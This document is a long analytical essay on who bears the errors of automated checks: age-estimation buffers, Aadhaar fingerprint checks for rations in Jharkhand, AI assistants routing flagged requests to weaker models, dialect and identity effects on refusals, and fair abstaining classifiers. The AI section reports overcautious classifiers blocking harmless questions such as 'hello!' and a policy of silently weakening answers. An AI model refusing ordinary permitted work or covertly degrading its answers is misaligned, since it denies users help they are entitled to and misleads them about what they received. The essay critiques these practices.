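The buffer cuts the share of 15-year-olds who get in from 34 to 5 percent, but 79 percent of 17-year-olds and a third of 20-year-olds then need another way to prove their age. The software is equally accurate in both columns. By adding the buffer, the operator shifts the burden of errors from the children it wrongly admits to older people who are old enough but have to provide more proof.

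#### What the trial measured

The trial measured how often systems accepted people of each age without a buffer:

| True age | Accepted with a limit of 13 | Accepted with a limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 47% | 25% (everyone under 13) |
| 12 | 63% | as above |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 98% |

(Seven providers' systems contributed to the first column of results and six to the second.)

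The limit of 16 matters most in Australia, where since December 2025 the law has required major social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. By these figures, about 14 percent of 16-year-olds would fail a face check despite being old enough. The report's text gives a lower rate, 8.5 percent, and doesn't explain the difference. The table behind the higher figure leaves out two providers that consistently did badly, so neither number describes the whole market. The systems made the opposite error far more often, accepting 73 percent of 15-year-olds.

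These results also cast doubt on the grey zone, since a buffer of two or three years looks too narrow for the systems' errors. The report states that 11- and 12-year-olds are "reliably rejected" when the limit is 13, but its table shows that the systems accepted about half of the 11-year-olds and most of the 12-year-olds. When the limit was 16, the systems accepted a quarter of children under 13.

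The Age Check Certification Scheme concludes that platforms with a minimum age of 16 should set the cutoff at an estimated age of 19 or above, because the systems reliably accepted people only from around that age. A higher cutoff would keep out more 15-year-olds, but even more eligible 16-year-olds would fail the face check and depend on whatever fallback the platform offered.

#### A generous test of fairness

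The trial divided people by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which the NHS uses to decide who gets a second reader for skin lesions. The average error was 2.55 years for the lightest two types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the darkest two. The report calls this "broadly consistent" because the errors pass the four-fifths rule, a benchmark from American employment practice. In the trial's version, a group passes if its error is between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average of the three groups, and the ratio for the darkest types was 1.11.

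That test is lenient because the average includes the group being tested, so a larger error for that group also raises the limit. If the other two groups' errors stayed the same, the error for the darkest skin types could reach 3.68 years before it failed the test, which is 43 percent more than the average for the other two. The current error for the darkest types is 18 percent larger than for the lightest, so a buffer just wide enough for light-skinned users would be too narrow for users with the darkest skin.

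An average error also doesn't show how often the system overestimates ages, which lets children in, or underestimates them, which shuts out people who are old enough. The report suggests that comparing these two errors by skin tone may be worthwhile, but gives only the average. It also mentions more wrongful acceptances of users with darker skin, and lower accuracy near the age limits for "female-presenting individuals", but gives no figures for either. It found no consistent evidence of worse results for First Nations people, but says its samples were too small. I wouldn't treat "broadly consistent" as evidence that groups will face equal numbers of wrongful refusals.

 

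### When the next step is a document

Several companies arrange their checks in a sequence, which the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* (2025) calls a waterfall. The system first infers an age from information such as how long an email address has existed. If the answer is unclear or close to the limit, it estimates the person's age from their face. If that is also inconclusive, it asks for an official document. Shops do much the same when a cashier asks a young-looking customer for ID.

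This arrangement spares most people the most intrusive step, but the last step requires official ID, which many young people don't have. According to the trial, First Nations people, recent migrants and younger users are less likely to hold it. The trial presents this as an argument for face checks, which need no documents. But when the fallback from a face check is a document, those in these groups who lack ID can't correct a wrong estimate.

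In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people aged 16, 30 percent have no document that the system accepts. Without a buffer, about 140 fail the face check, and 42 of those can't prove their age. If a buffer sends 800 of the 1,000 to the document check, 240 can't prove their age. Most of the errors with the buffer occur because some people lack passports, and a better document reader wouldn't remove them. A group with less accurate face estimates and fewer documents would do worse at each step.

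How often this happens is unclear because the trial didn't run the full sequence. It tested methods separately and assessed the sequence mainly from documents and interviews. Part F found no evidence of systematic bias in the arrangements it examined, but that means little because nobody measured who got stuck between the steps. Part D adds that some businesses using these systems weren't sure how to set the thresholds, and few providers gave clear guidance on when to ask for ID.

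Platforms also decide which users to check. Meta typically estimates a user's age from their face when they try to change their date of birth, while Snap does so at points such as account creation. A 16-year-old trying to correct a birth year they mistyped at sign-up might therefore face a check that a friend who looks the same age would not.

### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people. Low-income households are entitled to five kilograms a person each month, collected from a local dealer. In 2016 and 2017, the state of Jharkhand began requiring cardholders to prove their identity with Aadhaar, a national ID number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The dealer's machine compared the customer's fingerprint with the national record. It checked identity and did not predict who needed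 food, but it had a similar default, since a household could go without its ration if there was no match.

A match can fail even when people are who they say they are, because manual work has worn down their fingerprints, the internet connection has dropped, or nobody has linked the card to the right Aadhaar number. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, report that widows, elderly people and manual workers suffered most. A widow living alone has no relative at home whose fingerprint could be used instead. In the state's Ranchi district, cardholders received 49 percent of their entitlement after the checks became compulsory, according to Drèze's analysis of government data, which Scroll.in reported.

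#### How the exceptions worked

*Alternatives to Aadhaar based Biometrics in the Public Distribution System* notes earlier findings that Jharkhand lacked adequate backup systems and ways of reporting failures. In practice, people whose fingerprints failed often depended on the dealer's discretion. Drèze and colleagues describe a widow with rough fingerprints whose dealer used to give her rice anyway because he wasn't paying for it.

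After a public outcry over starvation deaths in 2017, the central government told the states to let people buy rations through an "exemption register" if fingerprint checks didn't work for them. Dealers could then serve people without a match, but the decision was theirs, even though the checks were meant to keep them from cheating. Because cardholders already relied on dealers to explain the rules for linking and authentication, they were poorly placed to argue when a dealer said the fingerprint check had failed.

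Some people never reached the machine because the state cancelled their ration cards. In 2017, it cancelled at least 300,000 that weren't linked to Aadhaar, calling them fake. Officials gave totals of up to 1.16 million at different times. A later survey found that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than others. The government had not told them about the cancellation. One of the cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

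#### The randomized study

The survey was part of a study by the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, who compared 87 administrative areas of Jharkhand that introduced fingerprint checks first with 45 that introduced them later. Before the checks began, about 20 percent of the grain supplied by the government never reached cardholders, and at most 3 percent of ration cards were fake.

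Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce these losses, but they excluded more people and made rations harder to collect, especially for vulnerable groups. One reason losses did not fall is that fingerprints address only one kind of theft. They make it harder for a dealer to record a sale to someone who never came, but he can still take a customer's fingerprint for 20 kilograms and hand over 15.

In July 2017, the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain each dealer needed. If the records showed that a dealer had grain left over, the government sent less the next month. It also counted grain left over from earlier months. In the areas with earlier checks, the average dealer had more than 7,700 kilograms in stock according to the records, about a month's supply, but many dealers had already disposed of some or all of it. The government cut their deliveries by about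 38 percent on average.

For every 100 kilograms that the government withheld over four months, cardholders received 49 kilograms less. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people, or 13 percent of beneficiaries in those areas, got nothing. The new rule also removed the spare grain that had let dealers make informal exceptions. A dealer who gave rice to a widow without a match would now have to make up the shortfall himself.

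Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. Drèze and colleagues dispute the claim that corruption fell. They argue that the government recovered some previously stolen grain only briefly, noting that the effect had largely faded within three months. Complaints then led the state to suspend the policy for almost a year. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar defend their method and interpretation in a reply titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*.

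The study has stronger evidence on fingerprint checks alone than on the new delivery rule. The finding that fingerprint checks alone excluded people without reducing theft comes from random assignment, and an earlier survey of 890 households by Drèze, Khera and others reached the same conclusion. The finding that theft fell under the new delivery rule comes from comparing the months before and after it took effect, when much else was in turmoil. A gentler introduction might have worked better, as the economists believe, but nobody tried one during the study. In a separate review of biometric ID in Indian welfare programmes, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar's first recommendation is to build in safeguards.

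### Chatbots, accounts and rations

Fingerprint failures can also affect people for longer than age-check failures. ChatGPT stops predicting an adult's age once they have proved it. If a social media platform wrongly blocks a 16-year-old, they may lose touch with friends for months, but they will look older with time. A ration check repeats every month, and worn fingerprints may never improve. If a person's fingerprint check has an independent 5 percent chance of failing each month, they have a 46 percent chance of missing at least one ration in a year. In reality, most people will miss none and a few will miss many, and those few are more likely to be old or to do hard manual work.

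Reversing the default is also easier to justify for rations. Take 1,000 ration cards of which 30 are fake, the highest share that the Jharkhand study found, and suppose that every fake card fails the fingerprint check along with 5 percent of the genuine ones:

| If the fingerprint fails | Genuine households refused | Fake cards served |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the ration | 49 | 0 |
| Give the ration and investigate later | 0 | 30 |

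Refusing grain when a fingerprint check fails turns away more eligible people than impostors. Wrongly refusing a family is also the worse error, because they may go hungry, while the state only loses some grain if it supplies an impostor. This calculation leaves out dealers, who might falsely report failed checks if people could still receive grain after one. Failed checks would therefore have to be properly investigated later.

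There could be a stronger case for restricting first with ChatGPT, because an adult who waits a day for the full version loses little, while a minor in the adult version may see harmful material. But this assumes that the adult can get the restriction lifted, so the case is weaker for accounts without a verification option. With social media accounts, neither error is trivial, and a platform could reasonably leave an existing account open for a few weeks while a user whose age is in doubt looks for a document.

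## AI assistants that pass flagged requests to a weaker model

An AI company may not know a user's age or why they are asking a question. If someone asks how a virus enters human cells, the company can't easily tell whether they are a student, a vaccine researcher, or someone planning an attack. Some companies therefore use a classifier, a smaller AI model that checks each request for dangerous subject matter. If the classifier flags a request, the assistant refuses it or a less capable model answers instead. The stronger model may be able to answer, but the company lacks information about the person asking.

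Suppose users send 100,000 biology questions, ten of them from people planning harm. A narrow filter flags seven of those ten and 1 percent of the harmless questions. A broad filter flags all ten and 90 percent of the harmless questions. The broad filter catches three more dangerous requests, but about 89,000 more harmless questions get a weaker answer. Those answers go to students, doctors and biologists, while the filter protects possible victims who will never know about it.

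### Biology questions in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would cause many false positives. Flagged questions went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's assessments had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic could have waited for a more precise classifier, but it judged that this would delay the model by weeks or months for everyone.

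The first classifier flagged some plainly harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that almost every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message. In one session he had typed only "hello!", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

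In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should flag, and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The new version was still supposed to flag harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm, so the fallbacks it eliminated probably involved requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer. The company did not publish the share of biology requests that still fall back or how many of those fallbacks are mistakes.

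People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork gained most, along with health professionals. Many requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using Fable, including the latest version, Fable 5.2, for professional biology research. Some users may therefore have seen no change despite the 85 percent fall in fallbacks. If virologists accounted for ten of every 100 fallbacks at launch, the total could fall by 85 percent without any more virology requests reaching Fable.

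An answer from a weaker model is usually better than no answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, yet got the highest score recorded up to then. On tests where Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top. Its ranking was much lower where evaluators counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately.

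### Restrictions that users couldn't see

Anthropic's biology fallback came with a notice, but it was easy to miss in some products. According to the benchmark article, evaluators using the coding tool Claude Code had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic at first did not tell users when Fable deliberately weakened its answers to requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic disclosed the policy in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

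Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Other critics worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

In Anthropic's explanation for the original policy, reproduced in Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making it robust takes time. It could aim an invisible one more narrowly, with very few false positives. But a researcher wrongly affected by an invisible safeguard would not know to complain or switch products, and Anthropic would rarely hear about the mistake. Like a lender's false refusals, these errors would leave almost no record. The visible policy may flag more people, but they can complain or switch. Willison welcomed the change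 but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

### Paying for a blocked request

Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before Fable produces any output. The user pays if the request concerned biology or AI development, or seemed to be an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning, but not if it concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It limits the charge to the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

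If Opus then answers, the user pays for that too, less a credit for part of the cost of switching models. A toxicologist with a legitimate question may therefore pay for both a blocked request and a weaker answer. The charge could plausibly deter attackers, who need many attempts to test a filter. But the low average false-positive rate does little to help the toxicologist, whose everyday work falls in a category that the classifier often flags.

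### OpenAI's checks on security work

OpenAI faces the same ambiguity with requests about computer security. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or someone hoping to break into it. The company published the document in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and acknowledged that its safeguards might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusted them.

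A week later, a user noticed that the model had become slower and seemed different. The user turned on detailed logs, found that GPT-5.2, an older model, was answering, and reported it in a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Other users attributed some of the wrongful flags to a bug that OpenAI then fixed. These are users' reports, so they don't show how many people lost access to the newer model or for how long.

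OpenAI gave users more choice with its later GPT-5.6 models. When a request needs an additional safety check, OpenAI tells the user that the answer may take longer. The user can wait or retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says it won't use this option to switch models silently.

However, if an account sends many requests that are flagged as risky, the checks can temporarily apply to every request it sends to two of the models. A security engineer might then wait longer for help with an unrelated spreadsheet. New flagged requests can extend this period, so someone who does security work every day could face the delay for much longer than someone who asks about it once.

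### Who can get trusted access

Both companies relax some restrictions for users who prove that their work is legitimate. OpenAI lets security professionals, as well as organizations doing authorized security work, apply for trusted access. In biology, it considers only eligible researchers at approved organizations. Customers must also list the network addresses they will connect from before using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized security model.

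Anthropic has one programme for defensive security work and another for life sciences. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the life sciences programme gives organizations access to the company's most capable models for their internal research.

A drug company or an established laboratory can therefore apply, but a biologist between jobs or a self-taught researcher probably can't. A student's access depends on whether their university has approval. Independent security researchers have a better chance because OpenAI accepts applications from individuals, but they still have to prove who they are. A security firm with managed access can't extend it to its clients.

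Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when deciding what to block on its Opus models, but does not list them. If they include an account's history, new users will be at a disadvantage because, like people with thin credit files, they have little history to assess.

An employer or a professional qualification doesn't prove good intentions. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, describes misuse cases that Anthropic published in September. Cases like these support the company's caution, but they also show why a scientific career can't be enough to earn trusted access.

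### Language, dialect and stated identity

Neither company appears to have published fallback rates by language, dialect or country. The available evidence concerns other filters and the models' own refusals. There is little of it, and the results conflict.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that check requests for AI-generated images. They used a language model to rewrite 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones in five varieties of English. The table compares NSFW-T, an open-source filter, with OpenAI's moderation tool:

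| Variety of English | Harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged | Harmless prompts OpenAI's tool flagged | Harmful prompts OpenAI's tool caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| African-American | 32.4% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged prompts in African-American English twice as often as those in standard English, and prompts in Chicano English nearly three times as often. Random typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount had almost no effect, so the dialect features caused the difference. OpenAI's tool almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it caught slightly fewer harmful ones in most of the dialects. Kim and colleagues caution that native speakers neither wrote nor checked the prompts.

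A low false-positive rate can be misleading if a filter works poorly in a language, because the filter may also miss most of the harm in that language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested how well five open moderation systems could tell hateful messages from similar harmless ones in 11 languages. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but were still close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for the company Tuteliq.

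Chat models can also give speakers of some languages less protection. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused 88 percent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data and 44 percent in languages with little.

Refusals of ordinary questions seem rare in newer models. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, an older model, refused 2 percent of the questions in Zulu and 0.4 percent overall. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall, or about two questions in 3,600. But counting refusals can miss the larger problem. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models often failed users of African languages by giving garbled or incomplete answers, without any safety refusal.

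Political questions produced much larger differences, with no consistent pattern. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of Swiss ballot questions, Grok refused 50 to 73 percent of them in French and 22 to 27 percent in German under two of the test conditions. Gemini's highest refusal rate, 98 percent, was in German, Switzerland's most widely spoken language.

#### When users say who they are

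*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models by giving them a short description of the user with each question. The models made more errors and withheld more information when the description suggested weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models react to a stated identity or to the way a person writes. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen 3 never refused, but Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse if the user claimed to be a Black man than if he claimed to be a white man.

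Only 38 of these 1,743 refusals were outright policy blocks. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma 3 evaded about 28 percent of requests from the self-described Black user, 5 percent of those with an instruction in African-American English, and 4 percent of those in standard English with no stated identity. Adding a personal description therefore made the biggest difference, while dialect made little. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found no gap between standard and African-American English in one test, where an open model refused 11 percent of paired prompts in each dialect.

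Wrongful refusals can depend more on the model than on the identity it is asked to adopt. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models by asking them to judge texts as a person from one of 15 groups might. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, models wrongly refused between 0 and 87 percent of the time. Across tasks and models, refusals averaged 14.7 percent for a Black persona, 12.3 percent for a white one and 4.2 percent for an able-bodied one. Newer models mostly refused less, though Google's Gemma 2 refused more than its predecessor. The personas described whose opinion the model should imitate, so these results don't show how models treat a Black user who asks an ordinary question.

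There is even less evidence on whether models hedge more with some users than with others. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compares how models express certainty when they answer the same questions in different languages. If a model sounds equally sure in a language where it makes more mistakes, speakers of that language get no warning to check the answer.

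### Rare catastrophes and everyday costs

Anthropic argues for caution because the possible harm is so large. If a biological attack would be a billion times as bad as one weaker answer, sending a request to the weaker model is worthwhile when doing so has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an attack. Some virology requests could plausibly meet that standard, even though almost everyone who sends them is honest. But a fallback prevents harm only if the stronger model would have given dangerous help that the weaker one can't. "What is protein?" could not meet the standard, because Opus, the weaker model, can answer it too.

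Weaker answers may also do more harm in total than any single one suggests. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the AI-development restrictions would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. If thousands of researchers get weaker help for months, some treatments could arrive later, which would harm patients. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the attacks prevented or the research delayed.

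The broad biology filter is easier to defend as a temporary measure. If Anthropic had delayed Fable instead, biologists would still have had to use an older model, and so would everyone else. That defence weakens the longer professional researchers remain restricted, especially those who can't join a verification programme.

The argument is also weaker for AI development, where the restriction could protect Anthropic from competitors as well as the public from misuse. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for this work while limiting everyone else.

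## Setting thresholds and targets to share errors more evenly

Anthropic published how much its biology fallbacks fell overall, but not which users still got the weaker model. An organization that counts its fallbacks by group has to decide which measures to equalize between them. It could equalize coverage, selective accuracy, total error after the fallback or waiting time, but making one of these more equal often makes another less equal.

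### Four targets in one example

Suppose a lender's model sorts cases into two confidence bands. For both group A and group B, it is right 95 percent of the time in the upper band and 70 percent of the time in the lower band. Group A has 80 percent of its cases in the upper band, and group B has 50 percent. Reviewers err on 15 percent of the cases they receive, whatever the group or band, and each review takes five days.

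A single threshold between the bands gives both groups 95 percent accuracy on kept cases, but it defers 20 percent of A and 50 percent of B. If the lender wants to defer only 20 percent of B, the model has to decide 30 lower-band cases for every 100 people in the group. It gets 47.5 of the 50 upper-band cases right and 21 of those 30:

B's accuracy on kept cases = (47.5 + 21) / 80 = 86 percent

| Policy | Deferred (A, B) | Accuracy on kept cases (A, B) | Total error rate (A, B) | Average wait in days (A, B) |
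|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 20%, 50% | 95%, 95% | 7%, 10% | 1, 2.5 |
| Defer 20% of each group | 20%, 20% | 95%, 86% | 7%, 14.5% | 1, 1 |
| Defer none of A, half of B | 0%, 50% | 90%, 95% | 10%, 10% | 0, 2.5 |
| Defer half of each group | 50%, 50% | 95%, 95% | 10%, 10% | 2.5, 2.5 |

Equal deferral adds 4.5 errors per 100 people in group B. Deferring no one in group A equalizes the total error rates, but only by leaving A's hard cases with the model. Deferring half of each group makes all four quantities equal, but it is arguably the worst policy for A because it sends 30 of every 100 A applicants to reviewers who are three times as likely as the model to get their cases wrong. Group B gains nothing, and in practice the extra cases would lengthen the queue for everyone.

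Moving the threshold can't bring B's error rate below 10 percent here, because reviewers already get every case where they are more accurate than the model. Better data on B or better reviewers could bring it lower. The lender can change waiting times separately by reviewing B's cases first. If B's reviews took two days and A's took five, the average wait would be one day in both groups, but a deferred applicant from A would wait three days longer than one from B.

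### Making confidence mean the same thing in every group

Letting a model abstain does not automatically balance its results. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstaining reduced overall error but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups.

The single threshold gives equal accuracy in the example because each confidence band is equally reliable for A and B. Bu, Lee and colleagues train models to have this property in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021). Sufficiency means that once the model has summarized a person's data, knowing their group adds nothing to the prediction.

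They prove that if the scores are accurate within every group, a higher threshold can only raise each group's accuracy on kept cases. A higher threshold drops the least confident cases, which are the most likely to be wrong when scores are accurate. It also can only raise each group's precision, which for a lender is the share of approved applicants who repay. Accurate scores within every group therefore rule out the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, in which abstaining made the worst-served group's results worse.

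The theorem doesn't guarantee equal coverage, and half of B's cases are still deferred. It also requires scores that are exactly right within each group. The training method only pushes a model toward such scores, using a penalty like the one Shah and colleagues apply to predicted amounts. With a small group, a developer may have too little data to check whether the method worked.

### Choosing each group's coverage

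An organization with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to control coverage directly. The method in Schreuder and Chzhen's *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) lets it choose the share of each group's cases that the model decides. The method also requires the model to approve the same share of every group's decided cases, and looks for the group thresholds that meet both conditions with the fewest errors.

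The method adjusts an already trained model and can set the thresholds without knowing anyone's outcome. A lender could therefore collect extra records from a small group without waiting to see who repays. The two conditions concern who gets an answer and what the answer is, not whether it is right, so a poor model can meet them, and groups with equal approval rates can still have different error rates.

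The conditions hold only approximately, within a margin that shrinks as the group grows. The margin on coverage is about ten times as wide for a group of 100 people as for one of 10,000. In tests on 1,000 German credit records, skipping 1 percent of cases was enough to make approval rates much more equal without reducing accuracy. However, results varied far more than on a census dataset of about 48,000 people. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that whoever handles the deferred cases does so accurately and fairly, and they warn users not to overlook this assumption.

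Approval rates among decided cases can mislead. Suppose a model approves 30 of 100 applicants and refuses 70. If it defers ten of the refusals, its approval rate among decided cases rises to 33 percent, although it has approved nobody new. Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* to explain why they count deferred people too.

### Abstaining without lowering a group's accuracy

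Yin and colleagues start from a trained model and set three limits. The first caps how often the system may abstain in each group. The second caps the gap between groups in a chosen measure, such as the approval rate. The third is that, when the system doesn't abstain, it must be at least as accurate for each group as the original model was.

For each training case, where the right answer is known, a solver chooses whether to keep, skip or reverse the prediction. Since the right answers for new applicants aren't known, two more models learn to imitate the solver's choices. The limits hold exactly for the solver's choices but not always for those of the two models, which matched the solver 76 to 98 percent of the time in training. In some tests, a group's accuracy ended up slightly below its original level.

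The method can reverse predictions because abstaining is sometimes not enough. Suppose a model approves 30 percent of one group and 70 percent of another. The rates may differ by at most 10 points, and the system may abstain on at most 10 percent of each group. Abstaining on approvals in the second group lowers its rate only to 60 percent, so the system would also have to turn 20 approvals per 100 people into refusals, if the accuracy limit allowed it.

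A formula gives how often a system must abstain to meet a target. Suppose two groups' repayment rates differ by 30 percentage points, and a model errs on 10 percent of each group. To bring approval rates within 5 points of each other without losing accuracy, the system has to abstain on at least 5.6 percent of the group with the higher repayment rate. If a 10-point gap is allowed, it doesn't have to abstain on anyone. Requiring similar abstention rates in both groups raises the overall error rate.

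"Without harm" refers to a group's average accuracy on the cases the model decides rather than defers. A person could still be worse off if the system reverses their approval, and so could a group if its deferred cases go to poor reviewers. The tests used census, criminal-justice and law-school records and involved no human reviewers.

### Deferring confident predictions that look biased

A system can also check for unfairness case by case. *A Fair Selective Classifier to Put Humans in the Loop* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues) describes a system that predicts whether people have a high income, which a bank might use to judge whether they could repay a loan. In the paper's example, the model is 74 percent sure that a woman in her sixties who works in sales has a low income. It predicts a low income for 90 percent of women her age in sales, but for only 40 percent of the men. It also predicts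 a high income for two of the three white men most similar to her, and for none of the three most similar people who are not white men. The system therefore rejects the prediction so that a person can review it.

If a prediction looks unfair and the model is also unsure of it, the system reverses the prediction. The table compares this approach with a model that decides everyone and with one that skips only uncertain cases. Both abstaining systems decide 80 percent of cases:

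| System | Overall accuracy | High-earning white men rated low-income | High-earning Black women rated low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides everyone | 78% | 33% | 60% |
| Skips uncertain cases | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Also checks for unfairness | 80% | 37% | 49% |

Skipping only uncertain cases helped white men and may have hurt Black women. The fairness check narrowed the gap, partly by making more errors about white men. The figures for Black women have margins of error of about 10 points, so the rise from 60 to 67 percent could be due to chance.

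The system can show the reviewer why it rejected a prediction. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea further. The explanation might expose a bias that the reviewer would have missed, but it also reveals the model's prediction. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, seeing a wrong prediction made people less accurate.

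### Borrowing evidence for small subgroups

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* presents a Bayesian method, one that combines a starting assumption with the evidence, designed for groups with few records. It sorts people into subgroups that match on every recorded characteristic, such as sex, type of job and working hours. If K of the N people in a subgroup had the outcome, the estimated rate is:

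estimated rate = (K + 1) / (N + 2)

The estimate is 20 percent if none of three people had the outcome, and 1 percent if none of 100 did. The method then tests separately whether the records are compatible with predicting "yes" for the whole subgroup and with predicting "no".

If three of six people in a subgroup had the outcome, both predictions pass, because six records are too few to rule either out. The method then chooses the prediction that best fits the broader groups these people belong to, such as everyone in the same type of job. If 51 of 100 people had the outcome, both predictions fail, because either would be wrong for about half the subgroup. The method abstains only when both predictions fail.

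An ordinary confidence threshold tends to defer decisions about people with little data. This method instead decides their cases using evidence from similar people, and defers well-documented cases whose predicted outcomes are close to 50-50. In one census dataset, 37 percent of non-white people were in subgroups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9 percent of white people, so this method should reduce deferrals of minorities.

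It may also send reviewers the wrong cases, since a loan officer can usually help more with an unfamiliar applicant than with one who is about equally likely to repay or default. If a small subgroup differs from the broader groups, the evidence borrowed from them will be misleading, and the subgroup will have too few records of its own to show the difference. The method was more accurate than three conventional ones on the subgroups it decided, but the researchers tested it on the same records they had used to build it, so the result is little evidence of its accuracy for new people.

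### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

A model can also indicate uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. Researchers call this rate coverage, but "hit rate" is clearer because coverage can also mean the share of cases a model decides.

To get a 90 percent hit rate, an operator might take 99 cases with known answers that the model was not trained on. For each case, the operator subtracts the probability the model gave the right answer from 1, so a higher number means a worse prediction. The operator then sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, every answer with a probability of at least 20 percent goes into the set. For example, if the model gives a person in a photograph a 60 percent probability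 of being a nurse, 25 percent of being a doctor and 15 percent of being a dentist, the set is "nurse or doctor".

The guarantee works because a new case's number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the other 99, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the cutoff. This holds for any model, as long as new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

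The guarantee holds only on average, so it can fail within a group, as Octadion and colleagues' tests on bird photographs showed. Separate cutoffs for each group address this, and many researchers came to regard equal hit rates across groups as the standard of fairness.

#### What happened when people used the sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how such sets affect people's decisions. The study recruited 600 people online for one of three tasks: naming someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming an occupation from a short biography, or identifying the emotion in a voice recording. Participants either had no help, saw sets built with a single cutoff, or saw sets built with a separate cutoff for each group. The groups were age groups for the photographs, and women and men for the other tasks.

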